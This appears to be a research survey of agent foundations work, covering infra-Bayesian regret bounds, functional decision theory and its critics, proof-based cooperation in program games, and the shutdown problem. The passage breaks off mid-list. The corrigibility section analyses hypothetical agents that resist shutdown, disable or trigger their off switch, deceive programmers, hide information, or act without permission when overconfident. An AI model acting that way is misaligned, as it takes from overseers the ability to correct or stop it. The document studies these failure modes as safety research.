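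Learning theorists measure success by regret, the gap between the reward the learner earned and what it could have earned by knowing the right hypothesis from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round approaches zero. When hypotheses describe the environment incompletely, the fair comparison is with the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy proved bounds of this kind in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) for a learner that repeatedly chooses among slot machines. Each machine has a set of possible outcome distributions, and an opponent may pick any distribution from that set each time the machine is chosen. Her algorithm, IUCB, adapts a standard method that assumes each option is as good as the data plausibly allow. The paper proves a general upper bound on IUCB's regret and another for cases where the best option is clearly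 separated from the rest. It also proves lower bounds in special cases, which show how regret must grow with certain measures of the problem's difficulty.

Appel and Kosoy extended this to much more general decisions in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). A hypothesis in the paper may claim very little. In one family, each hypothesis recommends one action in each situation and asserts that, if the agent takes it, the reward plus some score of the next situation will average at least c. It asserts nothing about the other actions. The proofs draw on recent mainstream work on how many trials a decision problem requires, and the bounds do not address computing time. The work is cumulative, since the 2025 paper builds on the 2024 one and both use the language of learning theorists outside alignment.

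*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) moves from proving theorems about the idea to comparing it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward. Infra-Bayesian agents are designed for worst-case robustness, so the result in the title is little evidence of how they perform in ordinary conditions. The paper cites the posts of 2020 and two expositions by Brittany Gelb from 2025, which suggests that newcomers can now learn the theory without going through its inventors. These regret bounds do not depend on logical induction or reflective oracles, so infra-Bayesianism is mathematically separate from the earlier chain of work, though the two share a motivation.

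### What became of the 2014 problems

The problem on Soares and Fallenstein's list that is nearest to a solution is how a reasoner with limited powers of deduction can approximate a probability distribution over complete theories of logic. They had suggested working with assignments of truth values that look consistent so far and discarding each one when a contradiction appears. Logical induction treats its worlds this way, and the theorem on limiting prices supplies the distribution. A companion problem asked for a satisfactory set of starting probabilities for logical sentences. Logical induction solves a restated version, which replaces the search for ideal starting probabilities with a test that the whole sequence of beliefs must pass. Someone who insists on certainty about general laws will not accept this as a solution, but no program can provide that certainty and also meet the other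 requirements.

The question behind the Löbian obstacle has also changed. It was originally how an agent could have very high confidence in agents that reason as it does. A logical inductor has a weaker kind of trust, which covers only its own later beliefs, and it builds no successors. Vingean reflection, the broader problem of reasoning about smarter agents, therefore remains open.

Naturalized induction, which asks how an agent should learn about a world that contains it, now has several partial answers. Wyeth and colleagues assume that all the players share an oracle, Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable predictor exists, and Kosoy proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2021. These answers start from different definitions, and no result yet shows that they agree. Ontology identification, the problem of finding the diamond inside a machine's model of the world, dropped out of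 this line of work, and none of these theorems addresses it.

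## Decision theory and cooperation between programs

The 2014 agenda's example of an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself belongs to two lines of research. In one, philosophers and MIRI researchers argue about what a rational agent should choose when someone else's behaviour depends on its reasoning. In the other, game theorists and logicians give each player the other's source code and work out which programs cooperate. Some people worked on both lines, which produced very different results.

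### Newcomb's problem

The usual test case for theories of rational choice is a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes and can take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already made her prediction and left.

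Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action it would most like to learn it had taken. Taking only box B is a sign that the box is full, so it has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is a sign that box B is empty, so it has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential agent therefore takes only box B.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action with the best effects, and its choice cannot change what is already in the boxes. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. A CDT agent therefore takes both. Usually the predictor has foreseen this and left box B empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

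Evidential agents do worse in another puzzle, the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be bad news about the lesion, and so gives up a pleasure without becoming any healthier. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) look for a single rule under which an agent takes one box and also smokes. They argue that even a causal agent recognises a difference between the two cases. If she could, she would commit to taking one box before the predictor looked at her, but she would see no point in committing not to smoke, because the predictor's choice depends on a model of her reasoning and the lesion's effects do not.

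### From timeless to functional decision theory

In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which he wrote up in 2010, the agent treats her choice as settling the output of a computation that may also be running in a twin's head or in a predictor's model. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, the agent chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation. She judges each policy by the probabilities she held before observing anything.

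In the Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a ride if she will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, and death would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once safely in the city, causal and evidential agents see no reason to pay, so the driver, who usually foresees this, leaves them behind. If the driver errs equally often in both directions, a policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, against $990,000 for a policy of not paying. An updateless agent follows the policy with the lower expected cost, so she pays even after she is safe.

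Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, took two ideas from this work, the choice of policies and counterfactuals about logical facts. Functional decision theory (FDT) followed in 2017. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) gives its rule in one line: choose the output of your decision algorithm that has the best effects across all instances of that algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares write it as

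FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ].

P stands for the agent's beliefs, x for her observations, V for the value of the outcome, and G for a graph of what depends on what. The operator "do", from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, sets one variable to a chosen value, updates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. A causal agent applies it to her physical act, which has no arrow leading to the prediction. A functional agent applies it to the output of her algorithm, which has arrows to both the act and the prediction. In Newcomb's problem she therefore calculates the same values as the evidential agent, $990,000 and $11,000, and takes one box. She smokes in the lesion problem because no arrow runs from her algorithm to the lesion.

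### Supposing that an algorithm gives a different answer

Applying the rule requires working out what would happen if this algorithm had a different output. But an algorithm's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to 6288 + 1048 = 7336, which could not have been otherwise. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares first try to define an operator that makes a logical sentence true and traces the consequences, but they say it isn't clear how to do this. They instead assume that the agent starts with a correct graph G.

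A causal agent also needs a graph, but Pearl explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for logical dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares call perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They find it encouraging that mathematicians reason well about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. This is weaker support than it seems, because a mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is false, while an agent that has worked out its own choice knows that every other choice is logically impossible. The five-and-ten problem arises from the same gap, since an agent can prove anything about an action it doesn't take by starting from the false premise that it takes it. Soares and Fallenstein had tried both graphs and proof search in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, but neither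 produced a finished theory.

### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic decision theorist, refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and published his reasons for doubting the theory in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). His first example is blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer will reveal an indiscretion, and ruin you, unless you pay $1. Schwarz assumes that a rational person picks the best option still available. You can no longer avoid being blackmailed, and losing $1 is better than ruin, so he concludes that you should pay. An agent that follows FDT refuses, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse.

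Defenders of FDT reject the assumption that only the remaining options matter. One commenter under Schwarz's post argued that if the blackmailer can predict perfectly, an FDT agent will never receive the threat, so the case is impossible. Schwarz replied that his blackmailer is very reliable but can err. Another defender suggested that the person deciding may exist only as a hypothetical in the blackmailer's prediction, and that his refusal makes this likely. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real. He concedes that on this point "neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises."

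Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the claim that functional agents end up with more utility. Schwarz objects that this depends on what one compares. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do better. Over a whole lifetime, people with a reputation for refusing may do better because they receive fewer threats. But that also depends on their environment, since someone might choose to punish functional agents. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. A causal theorist can reply that Newcomb's problem is then unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

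Schwarz's hardest case for the utility claim is about having children. A man knows that children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So he follows FDT and has children, while a causal agent in his position does not and is happier. The commenter who had objected to the blackmail case said that this one fails if every ancestor faced the same choice, since somebody must have started the line. Schwarz only assumed that the father did, and he doesn't see even a statistical sense in which functional agents do better here. He also suggests a simpler way to get the advantages of FDT, which is to build a causal agent that cares about others and has enough pride to hate giving in to threats. It would stay silent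 for its twin's sake and refuse to pay blackmailers without any new theory of choice.

His technical objections concern the impossible supposition that the algorithm had chosen differently. When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, box B would have been both empty and full. If the agent instead remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false, her probabilities become incoherent. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler constraints on preference, also covers FDT, but that theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

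The philosopher Kocurek, who rejects FDT, gives the most constructive answer to this part of the critique in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He points out that most people don't know which algorithm they run. Someone can suppose "my way of deciding, whatever it is, picks one box" without supposing anything impossible, because she might have had a different way of deciding. Schwarz had raised a similar possibility. An agent that is certain of its own source code, and stays certain of it under every supposition, still faces the difficulty. Some artificial agents may be like this. For them, Kocurek separates the "and" and "not" that a theorist uses to describe an agent from the "and" and "not" in the agent's own reasoning. The agent can then suppose a contradiction in its own terms while the theorist's description of its probabilities stays coherent. To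 evaluate the supposition, the agent reinterprets some of its terms so that the supposition is true. Kocurek admits he has no general rule for which reinterpretations are reasonable.

### MacAskill's bomb

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, starts from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the one she values most. He then describes an agent choosing between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice affects no one else.

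An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) takes Left, even though she can see the bomb. She does so because if her algorithm had output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done the same, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. MacAskill concludes that FDT violates a principle that any decision theory should satisfy.

Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, defended updateless theory. Updateless theory judges policies by the probabilities in the problem's setup, and giving the predictor an error rate already implies that other outcomes were possible. Taking Left therefore carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning, while taking Right almost always costs $100. Left is the better policy unless the agent would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid the fire. Demski's reply explains why the agent's choice isn't a mistake by her own standard, but it gives MacAskill no reason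 to adopt that standard once the agent sees the bomb. Another commenter noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If the simulation sees no bomb, it takes Left, so an agent who does see a bomb must be in the rare case where the predictor erred. An updateless agent then takes Right, which removes the conflict.

MacAskill also doubts that FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, as intended. The predictor might not run anyone's algorithm and might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. If this is a mere correlation, FDT recommends taking both boxes. Demski suggested accepting that result, but MacAskill thinks the appeal of taking one box never depended on how the predictor works. He adds that a lesion can be turned into a predictor by small steps, so at some point a tiny physical change must reverse FDT's recommendation.

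Whether two things run the same algorithm may not be a matter of fact. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever an ordinary one prints none, and omits it wherever an ordinary one prints it. The two machines compute different things if the sign means "negative" abroad, but the same thing in a different notation if it means "positive". The foreign calculator is physically the same either way, so FDT's advice may depend on how someone chooses to interpret the machine's output.

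MacAskill also distinguishes between evaluating acts and evaluating ways of deciding. CDT and EDT are theories of which act is right. When Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents prosper, they seem to be asking which decision procedure is best to have, which depends on the world and on the agent's computing power. A causal decision theorist can say that betrayal is the right act in the prisoner's dilemma but that it is better to be a person who cooperates. Demski's reply on this point is stronger. He says that "most utility" has a clear meaning in updateless theory, which is the highest expected value by the agent's own prior, and that FDT was partly vague by design because it was an umbrella term for several theories. MacAskill found it striking that the 2017 paper never mentions this criterion.

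### Two papers with different fates

Schwarz recommended that the journal accept the FDT paper after major revisions, but the editors rejected it because it had already gone through one round and still had serious problems. Schwarz says he didn't count his disagreement with FDT against the paper, since the arguments in published papers rarely convince him. He thinks a paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the literature, and support its claims coherently, and that this one only made a significant point. In his view, it moved between versions of FDT and ignored almost all the detailed formulations of CDT. The version he read also didn't mention two close relatives of FDT, Justin Fisher's disposition-based theory and David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, though the public preprint does name Gauthier among its forerunners. Schwarz denies that the paper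 was rejected because its authors were outside academia, and notes that leading philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions.

The other paper, "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Nate Soares and the academic philosopher Ben Levinstein, did better. MIRI announced it in a March blog post, *New paper* (2017), and said that FDT outperforms all earlier theories in every case discussed in the paper. Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented it at the Formal Epistemology Workshop that May. MIRI reported in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted it, and it appeared in the May 2020 issue (Levinstein and Soares, 2020).

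An anonymised journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* concentrates on cases where readers are expected to agree on the answer. In one, taken from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. He predicted yesterday whether you would be in Damascus or Aleppo, and he cannot change his plans. You value your life at $1,000 and can travel for free. For $1 you can buy a truly random coin and let it choose the city, and Death cannot predict how it will land. A causal agent treats Death's location as fixed, so she reasons that one of the two cities must offer at least a 50% chance of survival, worth $500 or more. The coin offers the same 50% chance but costs $1, so it is worth only $499. She therefore doesn't buy it, and she dies because Death correctly predicted which city she would pick. A functional agent compares the $499 with certain death if she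 chooses the city herself, so she buys the coin.

The manuscript discusses Joyce's and Frank Arntzenius's defences of CDT at length, which is how Schwarz wanted the other paper to treat its rivals. It acknowledges that a full version of FDT needs a theory of counterpossibles and a measure of similarity between algorithms, but argues that its cases are clear without either. One case, similar to MacAskill's Scots example, has a predictor who looks only at eye colour, and the manuscript says that an FDT agent should then take both boxes. Elsewhere it says that a reliable prediction depends on the agent's algorithm whatever means the predictor uses. It is hard to see how both claims can be right without the missing theory.

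So the journal published the paper although the main open problem remained unsolved. Publication does not show that the examples convinced causal theorists. In his report on the other paper, Schwarz had said that most of them would reject Ahmed's verdict in a similar case. The two papers' histories suggest that clear exposition and engagement with opponents made the difference, but the papers had different referees and only Schwarz has given his side. The published abstract is also milder than the workshop abstract, which called the counterexamples to both rival theories "fatal", a word the published version omits.

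### Players who can read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a program, which reads the other player's source code and outputs a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only their own program. J. V. Howard studied cooperation of this kind in 1988, and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the general theory in *Program Equilibrium* in 2004. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the usual scores for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

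The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots score 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 1, so two CliqueBots form an equilibrium. But if one copy contains a harmless extra space, both defect.

Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Benya Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Yudkowsky removed this weakness in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which grew out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Their FairBot searches for a proof, in a formal system T, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, and if they simulated each other they would loop forever. In fact they cooperate, for the following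 reason:

1. Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. Suppose that T proves P. Then FairBot's search finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates, and P is true.
3. T can verify step 2 by reading FairBot's code, so T proves "if T proves P, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves P.
5. Both searches find the proof, and both programs cooperate.

The argument also works for two FairBots with different code. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. A proof of P contains a proof that each one cooperates, so both searches succeed, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will too, so as long as T proves only truths, no opponent can exploit it to score 5. The most an opponent can score is 3, which another FairBot already gets, so two FairBots are in equilibrium.

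The theorem also implies that a program that sounds friendlier, one that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, will defect against its own copy. Let P now be "this program defects against its copy". If T proved P, the program would find the proof and defect, which would make P true. By the same reasoning as before, T proves P, so the two copies defect against each other. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell drew attention to such surprising results in 2022.

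FairBot has two defects. The first is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and take 5 points. The 2014 paper's PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but it exploits the unconditional cooperator. FairBot's second defect is that it cannot run on a real computer, because a search through all possible proofs never ends when there is no proof to find.

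Critch solved that problem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which became an article in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. His FairBot stops after searching proofs of length up to k. The original argument no longer works, because the proof guaranteed by Löb's theorem might be longer than k. But writing the number k takes only about log k symbols, so a proof in T about proofs of length k can be much shorter than k. Critch's version of Löb's theorem tracks proof lengths, and it implies that two bounded FairBots cooperate once k is large enough.

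Caspar Oesterheld's "Robust Program Equilibrium", published in *Theory and Decision*, describes a program that can cooperate without searching for proofs. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating and each program up the chain copies it. Against this program with ε = 0.01, a player who always defects averages only 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04. Oesterheld's "A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria" (2022) shows that this program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. The five steps need only one change. If T proves that FairBot cooperates, it also proves that the other program does, since that program either cooperates without simulating or copies FairBot.

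Recent work has checked these results and extended them to new settings. *Math for AI safety* describes a formalisation of proof-based games in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation comes with software that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes the FairBot derivation and uses language models as approximate interpreters of other players' policies. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends the theory to players who are only partly transparent to each other.

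### Why only one line accumulated theorems

The work on program games is clearly cumulative by the test of reuse. FairBot repaired a weakness in CliqueBot, Critch proved his theorem to make FairBot computable, and Oesterheld's note combines two earlier kinds of program. Some of these researchers knew each other, since Critch had commented on drafts of the 2014 paper, but the framework came from outside MIRI and a logic journal published Critch's theorem.

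The contrast arises partly because game theorists had already agreed on what counts as success. Anyone who doubts that a pair of programs is in equilibrium can look for a program that does better, and finding one would settle the matter. Researchers could also state each weakness as a problem for the next paper. But when MacAskill describes a case in which an agent following functional decision theory burns to death, the dispute over that theory remains unsettled, because its defenders say the agent chose correctly. Differences in talent cannot explain the contrast, since Yudkowsky and Fallenstein contributed to both lines of work.

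The missing definition of counterpossibles explains less than it appears to. Updateless theory is exact for one player in a game with known probabilities, and as Demski says, its policies are optimal there in a straightforward sense. MacAskill still rejects it, because he doesn't accept the prior as the right point of view for someone who can see the bomb. A complete theory of counterpossibles would not resolve that disagreement, and neither does simulation. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) had functional agents compete with causal and evidential ones and reported that the functional agents did well, but Schwarz had already granted that selfish functional agents might do better in some worlds.

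Kocurek's paper is an exception to the contrast. Kocurek, an outsider who thinks CDT is correct, narrowed a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares had stated. He showed that it does not arise for most human agents and offered a method for the remaining cases. The argument over principles continues. In June 2026, a LessWrong post titled "Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong" still cited MacAskill's critique.

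In program games, two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching alone, and the theorems do not settle which equilibrium real players would reach. The theorems also do not show that FDT is correct. A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem would still submit a FairBot if she expected to meet one, because her opponent reads her program, so her choice causes the cooperation.

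## Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

The 2014 agenda used a shutdown button as its test case for error tolerance because switching a system off is the crudest correction its makers can apply. Writing a program that stops on command is easy, but stopping an agent that can plan around the command is much harder. Whatever its goal, an agent can usually achieve more by continuing to run. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent therefore has a reason to disable the button or mislead the people who might press it.

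### The requirements of 2015

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagined a guard ready to set off a detonator and destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to its own destruction, so that it would have no reason to do this. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper that Armstrong co-wrote, tested this idea formally.

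They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' control as it builds new systems. Their mathematics covers a smaller problem. The programmers have a utility function U_N, a flawed first attempt at writing down their goals, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a function U that meets five requirements:

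1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no reason to cause the press.
4. The agent builds helpers and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues began by rejecting two natural ideas. The first is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. Suppose it has to maximise people's internal satisfaction and must learn what produces it. The programmers expect to correct any alarming behaviour by saying that they are dissatisfied. But the agent may be learning whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal, it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

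The second idea is to penalise deception and interference with the button. The agent would still benefit from misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways to do so that fall outside the definition of "deception". Soares and colleagues compare adding such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

### Balancing the two cases

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Its success depends on how much a shutdown is worth. Suppose that the agent's task is worth 10 and that the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. By giving up 1 unit of task value, the agent can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Its expected utility is then:

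| Value of a shutdown | Leave the button alone | Pay to prevent a press | Pay to cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent accepts a loss to prevent shutdown if shutdown is worth too little to it, and accepts a loss to cause shutdown if it is worth too much. An agent that prefers to be off but can't reach the button might even do deliberate harm so that someone presses it. The middle row avoids both problems, but only while the task is worth 10. If the agent wins a lottery and can achieve much more, it will prefer to stay on.

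Utility indifference restores the balance automatically. For each first action a, the designers add a correction to U_S:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

E stands for expected value. When the button is pressed, the first term gives the agent the value it would expect without a press, and the second cancels the value it expects from U_S. Its total expected value is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't sacrifice any task value to change the odds of a press. It still shuts down after a press because the correction doesn't depend on what it does next.

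One failure is that the agent won't give up anything, however small, to keep its helpers under control, which violates requirement 4. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines obey shutdown commands takes slightly more work. If it skips this work, a shutdown goes worse according to U_S, but the correction fully offsets that loss, so the agent has no reason to do the work.

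The other failure arises because the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, making the expected value given no press 10. The correction would give the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button, so the agent builds the arm. At larger scale, such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down in every outcome except the best. It might also interfere with programmers who would shut it down after what it considers good news. The agent therefore fails requirements 2 and 3, even though it would give up nothing merely to change the odds of a press.

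Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem. The agent would work out what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of what is likely given that nobody did. They considered the problem with helpers harder, because the method works by compensating the agent. Armstrong's version avoids that failure but makes the agent take bad bets. Even U_S is hard to write down, since an agent running a building site might endanger people if it stopped all its machinery at once.

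### Interruption during learning

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied a different danger in "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016). Their agent learns from rewards, and an interruption temporarily forces it to behave differently. If a supervisor often stops a cleaning robot when it enters the kitchen, the robot may learn to stay out, even though the kitchen needs cleaning.

Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. SARSA, a standard method, estimates the value of a situation using the action the robot takes next, so forced actions affect the estimate. Q-learning uses the best action available, whether or not the robot takes it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that methods like Q-learning, as well as a modified form of SARSA, can learn the best policy as if nobody had interfered, provided that interruptions are not too frequent.

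The result gives designers a choice among existing algorithms, which is more practical than anything in the 2015 paper. But it shows only that interruptions need not distort what the agent learns, and does not give the agent a reason to keep its off switch working.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for such a reason. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide. If she knows whether the action would be good for her, her decision gives the robot useful information.

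Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never makes mistakes will allow the action only when it is worth +10, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she instead makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

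0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

This reaches zero at e = 3/7, or about 43%. Beyond that point, the robot does better by switching itself off.

That is a fairly safe way to stop deferring. The danger comes from a robot that is more confident in the action, as a change in the first probability shows:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Error rate at which deferring stops being best | What the robot does beyond it |
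|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% | Acts without permission |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% | Acts without permission |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0% | Acts without permission |

A robot that is 99% sure will bypass anyone who errs more than about one time in fifty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain, it has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational human. For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

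Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as it gets better for her, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term increases with the robot's uncertainty and with the quality of her judgement. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The second term should sometimes outweigh the first, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

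Designers can't fix overconfidence by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then can't identify which actions are worth proposing. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more willing to defer reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

The paper also relates its result to utility indifference. If the robot treats the human's decision as a random event, like lightning, deferring is a gamble between acting and stopping. The gamble can't be better than both options, so the robot is at best indifferent to deferring. Its positive incentive to defer comes entirely from the assumption that the human's decision carries information about what is good for her.

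### When the robot learns the wrong lesson

Ryan Carey objected in 2018 that programmers may make mistakes when they specify what the human might want. If the true goal isn't among the possibilities the robot considers, it can become confident in a false one and ignore a shutdown command. This is a more formal version of the 2015 case of the drugged humans. It corresponds to the 99% row in the table when that figure is wrong.

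In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two reasons why an AI might not defer to a human. First, it might not value learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to the theorem that information never has negative expected value, so an agent that doesn't value information in this way has no reason to wait for the human. Second, an agent that does value learning might not be certain to learn what people prefer. For example, it could take a press of the off switch as a sign of panic.

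Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself whether the human would have been right to press it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic problem that the robot must already be trying to maximise the human's utility. Nobody knows how to ensure this, and an off switch is most needed when developers have tried to ensure it and failed.

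Later papers have modelled the players in the off-switch game differently. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) has chance first pick the rules of the game, including how good the action is, which makes it easier to analyse an irrational human. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's utility from what she communicates about her preferences. If her rationality is limited, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain, and it may do so even then.

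Carey and Tom Everitt proposed broader requirements in 2023. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, the agent should shut down when asked, keep a human informed enough to request shutdown when it would be beneficial, and ensure that shutting down causes no harm. The second requirement rules out an agent that obeys every shutdown command but hides information that would lead a human to give one. The third applies to cases like the building site, where stopping could itself cause harm.

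### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, studied the shutdown button without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. He also wants an agent that obeys the button, doesn't tamper with it, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In his setup, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, not what happens after the button is or isn't pressed.

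His First Theorem states that an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers being off. This is easy to see for an agent that maximises expected utility. If staying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4, reducing the chance of a press from 50% to 10% raises its expected utility from 7 to 9.4. Thornley derives the result from six weaker conditions, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists:

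- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.
- It doesn't care if probability shifts between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
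- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

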